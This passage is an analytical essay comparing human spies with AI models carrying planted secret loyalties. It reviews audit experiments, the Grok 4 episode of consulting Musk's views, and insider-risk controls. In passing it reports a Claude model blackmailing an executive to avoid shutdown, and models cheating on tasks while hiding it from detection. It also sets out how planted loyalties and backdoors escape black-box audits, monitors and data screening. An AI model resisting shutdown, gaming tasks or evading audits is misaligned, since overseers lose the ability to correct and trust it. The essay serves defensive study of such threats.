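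Their add-on also got the Llama version of Anthropic's model to admit 16 of its 52 biases, up from two without it, but the model never said it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would have had a list of odd habits but not the goal that explained them. For a secret loyalty, the equivalent would be a set of slanted answers without the name of the principal.

### What access an auditor needs

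Anthropic's original game suggests that auditors need weights and training data, while black-box tools worked best in AuditBench. These results conflict less than they seem to, because searching the training data helped most directly in the original game and the AuditBench agents had none to search. Anthropic also found that its automated investigator needed both data search and internal-analysis tools to win.

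AuditBench's best black-box tools also need more access than a public chat window provides. The auditor has to be able to make the model write the user's turn or continue text outside any conversation. The company running the model normally controls that formatting, so an outside auditor would need its permission.

The most useful extra permission for auditors may be to train the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a suspect model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but let only a small fraction of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it more readily than one that doesn't. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from a model without planted behaviour, though the seven didn't include the model that favours Russia.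 Auditors need to suspect roughly the right behaviour, but they don't need to know what triggers it. The method has not yet been compared with other techniques in a realistic audit.

Access helps less if the company's own original model is disloyal. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting a behaviour before they trained the add-on, so the add-on treated it as normal. Models then described the behaviour 8–10 per cent of the time, down from 22–26 per cent.

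### What a clean audit is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that a company could one day give a new model to people with a proven record of finding hidden goals. If they found none, he said, that would "provide some assurance". The strength of that assurance depends on how often they miss hidden goals.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty (an invented figure) and the auditors can recognise and discard every wrong guess. If they would find 58 per cent of such loyalties, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If they would find only 22.2 per cent, as with the hardest AuditBench models, it lowers the chance to about 8 per cent.

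The assumption about wrong guesses is generous. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues measured false accusations, and their auditors made one in all three cases where they could have.

An auditor's findings also depend on the information it is given beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents situations to tempt another, and a third scores the result from 1 to 10. They measured how often the tested model cheated on impossible coding tasks. With one pair of models, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the tested model's earlier behaviour. Much of this increase appeared when the auditor saw only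 a short description of an existing test for such cheating. In another comparison, giving the auditor a sample of real software cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The effects were inconsistent for the other two behaviours they tested.

Like Ames's polygraph examiner in 1991, an auditor looking for a loyalty nobody has announced has no tip to go on. The auditor could instead test separately for each principal on a list of possible ones, such as Banerjee's 25. But the auditor would still have to guess what help each principal would want, and each extra test would be another chance to accuse a harmless model.

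## Loyalty to a named person: a 2026 experiment and the case of Grok 4

In 2026, Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps auditors to have the right name on the list of possible principals they test a model against. They made test models loyal to one politician and audited them at five levels, each giving the auditor different information. In summer 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had noticed it looking up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. Nobody has shown that anyone planted a loyalty in Grok, but the case suggests how people might notice favouritism towards one person in a product already on sale.

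### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model, on example conversations. They also made a fourth version whose examples never showed it when to hold back. The loyalty was meant to appear only with users whose extreme views could benefit the politician, and the model would then encourage those users, even towards violence.

The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations where it was meant to. An AI judge classified most of the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all false positives, so the true rate is probably slightly lower. The three main versions almost never encouraged an extremist who supported a different politician. Further models, trained on data with only a small share of loyal examples, showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of the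 conversations where it was meant to appear and in at most 1.5 per cent of those where the user wasn't extreme.

The fourth version was much less precise. It encouraged 39 per cent of extremists who opposed the politician and 19 per cent of those who supported someone else. Most of these mistakes involved politicians who resembled the intended one. It encouraged supporters of one such politician in 9 of 17 conversations, and supporters of a less similar figure in none of 11. The samples are small, but the model seems to have become loyal to a type of politician rather than one person, and whoever planted the loyalty might not notice this without proper testing.

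Kwon's expectation that planting a loyalty takes far more data than planting a simple backdoor also held here. A backdoor that made the model answer one fixed phrase with another worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed more than 60 times as many and was still less reliable.

### Five levels of knowledge

At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that such an objective can be loyalty to someone. The third level added the situation that activated the loyalty, the fourth instead added the politician's name, and the fifth added both. Lamerton and Roger treat the fifth as an upper limit because an auditor who knows that much has little need for an audit.

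They tried five fixed methods at each level: asking the model directly whom it served, writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue, doing the same with its supposedly private notes, having it continue a text outside any conversation, and having it write the user's messages as well as its own. The last two had worked on the model in Anthropic's auditing game.

An admission counted only if the model named the politician, described the right situation and said what it would do. The AI judge flagged possible admissions, and the researchers then read each one and rejected about a third.

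| What the auditor knew | Admissions, all five methods | Admissions, direct questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 | 0 of 120 |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0 of 600 | 0 of 120 |
| The situation that activates it | 0 of 600 | 0 of 120 |
| The politician's name | 29 of 600 | 13 of 120 |
| Both | 62 of 600 | 19 of 120 |

The table gives the combined results for all four versions. Direct questions that mentioned the politician succeeded in 7 to 17 per cent of tries, depending on the version. The exact figures are a little uncertain because Lamerton and Roger report 71 confirmed admissions in their text, but their full results add up to 103.

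At the third and fourth levels, the models sometimes described the situation when given the politician's name, but never produced the name when given the situation. The unmodified Qwen models made no matching admission in 450 tries with the name, so the trained models weren't simply inventing a plausible story around it.

### Asking a model whom it serves

A success rate of one in ten can be enough, because questions to a model cost almost nothing and the auditor can start each conversation afresh. Milmo, by contrast, had one interrogation with Philby, who remembered every question he had already answered. At a one-in-ten rate, thirty questions would produce at least one admission about 96 per cent of the time. Going through Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals would take 750 questions.

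Recognising a true admission is harder. Lamerton and Roger could do so because they had planted the loyalty and knew all three parts of the answer. Models under this kind of pressure often make up hidden objectives to suit the question, and an auditor who knows only the name can't tell an invented situation from a real one. The researchers warned their judge about this in its instructions. Because they counted only complete matches, the unmodified models appear to have confessed to nothing, though some may have confessed to other things.

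An auditor can deal with this by asking the same questions about several people and comparing the answers. Using everything they knew, the researchers questioned the middle-sized model about the real principal and four other politicians, 50 times each. It made a matching admission in 18 per cent of tries for the real principal and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. That difference is visible among five names, but if there were 25 names and every wrong one scored about 6 per cent, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one reached 14 per cent by luck, so the auditor would have to question the leading candidates again.

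Answers can also depend heavily on details of the models and the questions. In an earlier version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, direct questioning with the politician's name failed in all 40 tries. If the true success rate had been one in ten, the chance of that would have been only about 1.5 per cent, so the difference between the two versions probably wasn't just luck. A company's report that its model denied having a secret loyalty is therefore very weak evidence that the model has none.

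None of the five methods had the auditor pose as the politician, the way the FBI agent posed as Rocha's Cuban handler. That approach might not have worked on these models, because they had learned to react to a certain kind of user and may have revealed no more to the politician than to anyone else. A broadly loyal model might respond differently.

### Untouched models that also looked loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to test another, to run 20 conversations with each model at each level. When given both facts, Petri played one of the politician's supporters, who was frustrated and ready to do something drastic. This is closer to a sting than to an interrogation, because it gives the model a chance to act. The researchers read the conversations by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 8 to 10 of the 20 for each of the three main versions.

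They also found it in 14 of 20 conversations with the smallest Qwen model before any training, when the model had no loyalty to anyone. The planted behaviour is helping a user with something harmful, and a small model with weak safeguards will often do that for anyone who asks. At the first four levels, Petri's scores for the trained models were largely the same as for the untrained ones. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Petri found worrying behaviour whether or not anyone had planted a loyalty.

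A harmful answer that benefits a politician is weak evidence of loyalty to that politician. To test for loyalty, an auditor has to change the name and leave everything else the same. When the researchers did this with the middle-sized model, three of Petri's four scores were clearly higher for the real principal than for the alternatives. Ames's investigators did something similar when they compared his deposits with the dates of his lunches.

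The comparison worked because the situation Petri had to create was known in advance. Without that knowledge, an auditor has to try every plausible principal in every plausible situation. Testing Banerjee's 25 principals in a hypothetical list of 40 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 20,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. With the 500 to 2,000 principals on Banerjee's longer list, the total rises to between 400,000 and 1.6 million, and the right situation may still not be among the 40.

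Inspecting the model's internals might avoid the search for situations that reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this, but they suggest that others should. *LoyalLens*, a software project that apparently hasn't been independently reviewed, reports perfect separation of loyal from ordinary models in the smallest Qwen size, even on prompts unrelated to the loyalty. It uses a direction in the model's activity, much like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents. Its developers say a direction found for one principal doesn't work for another, so an auditor using this method would also need the principal's name.

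### Screening the training data

The most effective defence was to read the training data. The researchers mixed loyal examples into ordinary conversations at 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the total. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on how worrying it would be to train on them. In the mixture with the fewest loyal examples, 1 of the 3 conversations it gave its top score was loyal. In the other two mixtures, 3 of 5 and 5 of 7 top-rated conversations were loyal.

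Haiku probably missed more than half of the loyal examples in its samples, since 100 random examples from the weakest mixture should include about three. Finding one was enough, because there is no innocent reason for training data to show an assistant coaching someone in political violence, and a single such example would justify a full investigation.

This result is probably more favourable than a real case would be, for two reasons. First, loyal examples were common in the experiment's data. If an attacker hid 250 of them among a million conversations, then at the rates in the weakest mixture, Haiku would give its top score to about 80 loyal conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer would have to read about 250 of those top-scoring conversations to expect to find a loyal one. Second, the examples were shocking. Banerjee's imagined attacker wants gentle nudges towards Pyongyang's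 view, and each nudge could pass for an opinion. Other researchers have also transferred traits to a model through data that looks innocuous, which a screen for worrying content wouldn't catch.

The experiment used fairly small open models and one kind of loyalty, with the principal and the behaviour both chosen in advance. Anyone planting a loyalty in a leading commercial model would have to get past more staff and checks, but could also get better data. It isn't obvious which difference matters more. The loyalty also appeared less often in Petri's improvised conversations than in tests that resembled the training examples, and in the models trained on mixed data it appeared in only 3 of 300 conversations. A loyalty that seldom activates is hard for an auditor to find, but it is also of little use to the principal.

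### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and users could read that chain of thought along with the searches Grok made. By the next day people on X, the social network Musk owns, were passing round examples in which Grok searched for Musk's views. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked about Israel and the Palestinians and counted the sources Grok cited. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 referred to Musk's views, and credits Howard with documenting the behaviour first. The programmer Simon Willison followed the trail back through several earlier users.

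In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes repeating the test with a paid subscription. He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, searched X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel". He got this on his first attempt, but another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and gave a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides.

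Journalists found the same pattern on other subjects. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that when TechCrunch asked about immigration, Grok's answer included a section on its alignment with the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Grok didn't search for Musk's views when asked about innocuous subjects. In the news agency AFP's tests, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, most of Grok's answers didn't mention Musk. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok found that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the election, then wrote that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision".

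In that last answer, Grok went beyond Musk's posts and inferred what he would probably think. A broadly loyal model would need the same ability. But this is only one answer, and a chatbot asked to guess a politician's view of a new law would make the same kind of inference.

AFP also asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, and it replied that this was "not a default or mandated step". This was probably an accurate description of its instructions, but it would have reassured a user who hadn't seen the searches. People found out what Grok was doing by reading its searches, not by asking it.

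### What xAI said and changed

A company running a chatbot can steer it with a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Unlike a trait in the weights, these instructions are written in ordinary language, and someone can change them in minutes. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, the text it gave didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

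xAI responded within days. On 13 July a comment in the prompt said that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was not the desired policy for a "truth-seeking AI", and that the company was working on a fix to the model itself. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) sets out these changes by date. On 15 July xAI explained publicly that when someone asked Grok what it thought, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line telling Grok to answer from its own independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

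xAI also published no safety report when it released the model. Marks, of Anthropic, called this "reckless" and pointed to the searches for Musk's views as an undocumented behaviour, Fortune (2025) reported. He works for a competitor, but outsiders did have very little to go on. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It divides the main risks into malicious use and loss of control, and a model that leans towards its owner doesn't fit easily into either. Nor could outsiders have screened the training data. In the index that Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* belongs to, xAI scored zero for disclosing which of its own products supplied most of the user data it trained on.

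### Two unauthorised edits

According to xAI, people inside the company had twice changed Grok's prompt without permission earlier in 2025. In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said Musk wasn't involved and xAI had reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

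The second edit came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, in answer to questions about unrelated topics such as business software. xAI said in a statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

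xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past the review. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, and this led some people to suspect him, but there is no public evidence that he ordered it. Grok told users what the edit had instructed it to say. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* rightly treats this as unreliable, since a model can invent such an account.

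The May edit was a real example of broad activation with a fixed action. Grok pushed one message whatever the question, so users noticed within a day. A more careful insider would have limited the message to conversations about South Africa, where it might have passed for an ordinary bad answer. The edit shows that one person inside an AI company could change the political content of a widely used chatbot without approval. Changing the weights would be harder, but the result would also be much harder to read and reverse.

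Publishing the prompts helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July, xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's prompt for antisemitic messages Grok had posted. Willison found that this line was missing from the history of prompts the company had published. He thought xAI should publish each new prompt automatically.

### Fact and inference

Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political questions. Several people reproduced this independently, and xAI admitted it. The behavior probably didn't come from an instruction in the prompt, though this is an inference. Grok recited its prompt to anyone who asked, and the prompt contained no apparent attempt at concealment.

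It is less certain that Grok worked out for itself whose views to consult. Willison suggested this explanation four days before xAI did, and it fits his finding that Grok no longer searched for Musk when he stopped asking for its own view. It also fits another fault that xAI reported at the time. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet, found a joke that called it "MechaHitler", and gave that as the answer. In both cases the model lacked an answer about itself and searched for one. But xAI has an interest in this explanation, and outsiders could not examine the weights or the training data. Training that deliberately favoured Musk could have produced the same searches.

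There is no evidence of such training. Someone hiding a loyalty to Musk would also be unlikely to let the model's output show plainly that it was looking up his posts. Under Forethought's definition, Grok's behaviour doesn't count as a secret loyalty unless someone intended it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* still cites a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, that "systematically" consulted one person's views. "Systematically" is too strong, because the behaviour varied between users asking the same question and AFP didn't see it in most of its tests.

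Musk has been open about wanting to change Grok's politics, writing in July 2025 that he was working on fixing its "woke" answers. The New York Times put questions from a survey of political ideology to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Musk had evidently not got exactly what he wanted, even though he could change the model whenever he liked and didn't have to hide it.

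The new line in the prompt was meant to stop the searches, which had revealed that Grok was consulting Musk's views. If its answers still lean towards those views without the searches, a reader of the chain of thought would see nothing odd. Anyone checking for that would have to ask each new version the same questions, as the New York Times did.

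## What the human cases and the AI cases have in common

The table below compares the human cases with the AI ones. It includes Grok 4 because people noticed it favouring one man's opinions, although nobody has shown that anyone planted a loyalty in it.

| Case | How long it lasted | Checks that missed it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby, MI6 | 29 years from recruitment to confession | A search of MI5's records in 1940; interrogations from 1951 that produced no confession | An old acquaintance he had tried to recruit |
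| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Almost nine years | Polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991; a background check in 1991 | A colleague's report about his money, then the match between his deposits and his meetings |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | 21 years, with breaks | One background reinvestigation, in 1996 | Material from the KGB's file on him |
| Ana Montes, DIA | 16 years | A background check, a polygraph test, two reinvestigations and an interview about a colleague's suspicions | Clues about an unnamed Cuban agent, which the DIA matched to her |
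| Manuel Rocha, State Department | About 40 years | Whatever vetting his posts required | An FBI agent posing as his Cuban handler |
| Cuba's double agents against the CIA | About two decades | The CIA's validation of its agents | A defector from Cuban intelligence |
| Britain's double agents against Germany | Most of the war | German officers' judgement of their reports | Nothing during the war |
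| Anthropic's sleeper agent models | An experiment | Three kinds of safety training | A probe of the models' internal activity |
| The model in Anthropic's auditing game | An experiment | One team's black-box search | Training data, internal activity and unusual questioning |
| The models loyal to a politician | An experiment | Questions that didn't name the politician | The politician's name; screening of the training data |
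| Grok 4 | About a day after release | Whatever tests xAI ran beforehand | Users who read its searches |

Researchers built the three kinds of test model themselves, so the last column in those rows shows which methods work when somebody already knows there is something to find.

### Access, examinations and excuses

Every mole in the table used access that an employer had granted. The test models had no such access, since they were tested in laboratories with no secrets to betray, but organisations now give ordinary models jobs that come with similar access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users and that AI models now run on classified military networks. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI "co-workers"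 helping its analysts to draft key judgments, according to *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026). A secretly loyal model helping to draft those judgments would be doing something close to Montes's job.

Moles and test models also passed examinations because the examiners asked about situations in which the loyalty didn't show. In 1991 Ames could truthfully deny having financial difficulties because he had plenty of money. The sleeper agent models wrote sound code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2023. Examiners can ask better questions when they have better information. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* admitted their loyalty only to auditors who knew the politician's name, and Ames's examiners in 1991 didn't know about his unexplained money.

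In nearly every human case, somebody noticed a warning sign but accepted an innocent explanation for it. Vivian attributed Philby's communism to youth, Ames's colleagues believed that his wife's family was rich, and Hanssen's managers accepted that he had broken into their computers to demonstrate poor security. Auditors of AI models have more often made the opposite mistake of suspecting harmless models. The UK AI Security Institute's team, for example, accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. The closest AI counterpart to the human cases is the automated agent that noticed sabotage in individual conversations with Anthropic's saboteur models but left it out of its overall report on two of them. xAI's explanation of Grok's searches may well be correct, but outsiders can't check it any better than Ames's neighbours could check his story about an uncle in Colombia.

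Scheduled checks exposed none of the people in the table. Information from the other side exposed Hanssen, Cuba's double agents and, in part, Montes, while a private acquaintance exposed Philby. Ames is a partial exception, because a colleague's tip and the CIA's own study of his bank records identified him, though his regular reinvestigation had cleared him. In the AI experiments, the equivalent of outside information was something auditors couldn't get through ordinary questioning of the model, such as its training data or the name of its principal. The likeness is loose, because the researchers supplied this information themselves, whereas the FBI had to buy the KGB's file on Hanssen.

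### The spies nobody caught

A handful of famous cases is a poor sample, partly because a spy who lasts 20 years is more likely to become famous than one who lasts a week. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. It uses a database that the Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept for 30 years, and groups the offenders by when they began.

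| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the only or main motive | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |

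The wider record supports the impression that routine checks rarely catch a spy who is already inside. Herbig's sources mention methods of detection 258 times, including 83 mentions of surveillance and 71 of tips. Suspicious polygraph results are grouped under 43 "other" mentions, along with documents captured in the Iraq War. But surveillance usually starts after someone has come under suspicion, as it did with Hanssen, so many of those 83 mentions probably involve an earlier lead that the sources leave out. Herbig also warns that the authorities often withhold how they caught a spy, and that published accounts may be vague or even "doctored". The figures therefore don't show how often the decisive lead came from abroad.

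Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers heartening, but much of it may come from the way the cases were collected. In the 1980s the authorities stopped many young servicemen who had tried to sell information but had not yet passed any. Among people who did pass information, 40 per cent of the earliest group lasted at least five years, as did 42 per cent of the 1980s group. The share fell only in the latest group, to 25 per cent, and the study ended in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 couldn't have reached five years by then, and someone who began in 1995 and was still undetected isn't in the data. Herbig couldn't count Rocha, who had been working for Cuba for some 30 years by 2015, because nobody had caught him yet. The latest group also contains more people who leaked to the press or broke export controls, and those offences may take less time.

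The data on motives have the same problem. Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209, and loyalty to another country or cause for 52. If people like Montes are harder to catch than people like Ames, the true share motivated by loyalty is higher than a quarter. Among those who began after 1990, the two motives are already almost equally common.

The most common warning sign was trouble with debt, which Herbig found reported for 68 people before they began spying. Another 44 entries record unexplained affluence during the spying, and 29 record a radical change in behaviour before or during it. Published accounts leave a lot out, so the signs may have been more common than these counts suggest. But reporters looked for them only after the arrest, when they were easy to recognise.

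The larger difficulty is that Herbig studied only spies. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 per cent of all employees have trouble with debt. Debt trouble would then roughly double the odds that an employee is a spy, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 450, but almost every employee with debt trouble would still be innocent. Unexplained affluence should be a much stronger sign because it is rarer among honest people, but fewer than three in ten of the 155 people who succeeded in passing information showed it.

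The record also leaves out some of vetting's successes. An applicant who meant to spy but withdrew when he heard about the polygraph test never became a case, and neither did one whom investigators rejected because of his debts. So the cases show that an employee who has passed vetting may be disloyal, but they can't show that vetting is useless.

The AI record is even less representative. Nobody appears to have publicly identified a secret loyalty planted in a commercial model. There may be none, or they may be well hidden. Every success rate for AI audits comes from behaviours that researchers planted using methods they chose, and a real attacker could try several methods and keep one that auditors miss.

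### Re-examining models and their past work

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, proposes that intelligence agencies appoint AI counterintelligence officers who would work for the agency and not for the company that supplied the model. The officers would track which data each model had used and which reports it had helped to write. They would also look for models that behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, a behavioural indicator in the counterintelligence sense. Graves expects most such anomalies to have innocent explanations.

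Her main concern is models that misbehave without anyone planning it. She describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. But the officers' questions don't depend on where the misbehaviour came from, so they would be just as useful against a planted loyalty. Putting the officers in the agency also helps if an executive at the supplier planted the loyalty.

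Graves wants agencies to reinvestigate models periodically, as they are supposed to do with people, instead of approving a model once when they buy it. The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once in 25 years. For a model, vetting would mean repeating a set of tests when the model's training changes, developers discover a new kind of fault, or the threat changes.

The human cases suggest that re-examination has limits. Ames, Hanssen and Montes all passed reinvestigations, and repeating a test that has already failed to detect a hidden loyalty adds little. Re-examination is most useful when the examiners have learned something since the last time, such as the name of a possible principal, or have a new tool. Graves gives the example of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate some of a model's internal activity into sentences. When a model called Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a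 training task, the translation indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection, which its visible output didn't show. Graves calls these translations a second channel of evidence, but only a partial one.

Graves also wants agencies to reassess a model's past work if it proves unreliable. The supplier can correct the model, but it can't withdraw an intelligence estimate or undo a decision based on it. The same problem remained unsolved after Montes's arrest, because nobody could list the conclusions she had influenced. Graves compares this problem with Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because it assumed Egypt wouldn't attack without air superiority. That wrong assumption did that much damage without anyone being disloyal, and checking individual facts wouldn't have corrected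 it.

To reassess a model's work, an agency would need to have recorded which version helped with which report and kept those records. The search for Montes was harder because the air force hadn't kept its passenger lists. If the raw reports were still on file, analysts or a different model could summarise them again and check whether the original summaries were consistently biased in one direction. Redoing years of work this way would be slow, and it would miss any bias that the analysts or second model shared with the first.

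### Treating a model as an insider

Pistillo and colleagues, three of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable as a claim about harm, because a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaks it, and official definitions of insider risk don't require bad intentions. But in their conclusion they call the models themselves functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which their evidence doesn't support. Most of that evidence comes from experiments in artificial situations, and they accept that deployed models may behave differently.

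Pistillo and colleagues also point out that most American rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so a programme that monitors employees may not cover a model with the same access. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls to limit the harm if testing and monitoring both fail. These measures correspond fairly closely to vetting, behavioural indicators and compartmentalization.

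The monitoring has to be continuous because a record is of little use if nobody reads it, as the FBI found with Hanssen's searches. Pistillo and colleagues want monitoring that can promptly report and block a harmful action. The volume of requests would make this difficult. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users made one request a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, somebody would have to deal with 1,300 false alarms a day.

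The most useful lesson from the human cases may be that agencies should define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access. Hanssen's security breaches and Montes's lie about her degree were grounds for removing their access whatever their loyalties, but managers considered each incident separately and found a reason to overlook it. A written rule makes incidents harder to overlook, especially if it names specific acts. Herbig describes a 1994 poll in which people were evenly split between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and first advising the colleague to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour with an obvious connection to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, more readily than drinking or marital trouble. For a model, the rule might name opening files unrelated to its task or trying to extend its own permissions.

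Angleton's suspicions ruined careers, but a false alarm about a model doesn't, so agencies can apply a stricter rule to models than to people. They may still be tempted to make exceptions for a model they need, just as the DIA made one for Montes when it was short of analysts.

Pistillo and colleagues urge the government to deal with AI insiders as it has "successfully" dealt with human ones. Their own examples of insiders include Hanssen and Montes, so "successfully" is too generous to the existing programmes.

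### Controlling who can change a model

Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, so defenders can watch the people in a position to do it for the usual indicators. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for an insider to tamper with a model. It doesn't list money separately, although money was the main motive of almost half of Herbig's spies. Investigators can examine the bank account of an engineer who altered a model's training data, though the model itself has none.

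In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call on developers to adopt "zero trust" for access to the training process, so that nobody, including executives, can change the data, code or weights just because of their rank. This applies compartmentalization to the people around the model. It addresses failures like Hanssen's, whose seniority gave him access to files he had no need to see, and like the edit to Grok's prompt that bypassed xAI's review.

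Including executives in the restrictions matters because Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of planting a secret loyalty. They are also best able to remove the restrictions, as the FBI's leaders did with their case system in October 2001. Enforcing a rule on a chief executive probably requires someone the chief executive can't overrule, such as an outside auditor.

Kwon and colleagues also want the systems that evaluate and monitor a model to come from a different source than the model. Philby's career shows why, since Menzies gave him the report that described Philby himself. AI monitors can be compromised too. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter, with so little effect on its other performance that testers could miss it. Someone with access to both a model and its monitor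 could plant matching loyalties in them.

They advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers. The CIA's agents in Cuba confirmed one another's stories because Havana controlled most of them, and a government that relies on one company's models for every task could be in a similar position. If, to use invented figures, each company's models independently had a 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty, a government with one supplier would have a 5 per cent chance that all its systems were disloyal. With four suppliers, that chance would fall to about 1 in 160,000, but the chance that at least one supplier's models were disloyal would rise to about 19 per cent.

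Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Having several suppliers helps against slanted analysis, because analysts can compare the models' answers and notice one that differs. It makes the theft of secrets more likely unless the government also divides the secrets among the suppliers, because a single mole can leak whatever it can read. A coup may fall between the two, since Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of military systems might be enough if the rest did nothing.

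The calculation also assumes that the suppliers are independent. *AI Integrity* lists poisoning public datasets as one way to tamper with a model. Companies that train on the same poisoned data could end up with models that have the same hidden behaviour.

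## Where copying, triggers and opacity break the analogy

Buying from several suppliers helps because all copies of one supplier's model count as a single suspect. An intelligence service with 20,000 staff, by contrast, must judge the loyalty of each person separately, and it learns little about the others by catching one mole. The comparison with moles also assumes that the suspect knows whom they serve and has a life outside work that investigators can examine. A model may differ on all these points, sometimes to the defenders' advantage.

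### One loyalty in every copy

In 1985 the KGB had two sources on the same American agents because Ames and Hanssen had separately decided to sell secrets. Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model has to succeed only once, because every copy has the same weights and therefore the same loyalty, whether it drafts contracts, checks software or summarises intelligence reports. The loyalty may also reach later models if the developer uses that model to help train them.

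Compartmentalization gives less protection against a disloyal model that is copied throughout a service. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service divides its staff into 200 compartments and has five moles. At least 195 compartments are clean. If the service then gives all 200 the same disloyal model, every compartment has a traitor. The need-to-know rule still prevents a copy in one compartment from reading and handing over another compartment's files, but the rule relies on there being only a few traitors to contain.

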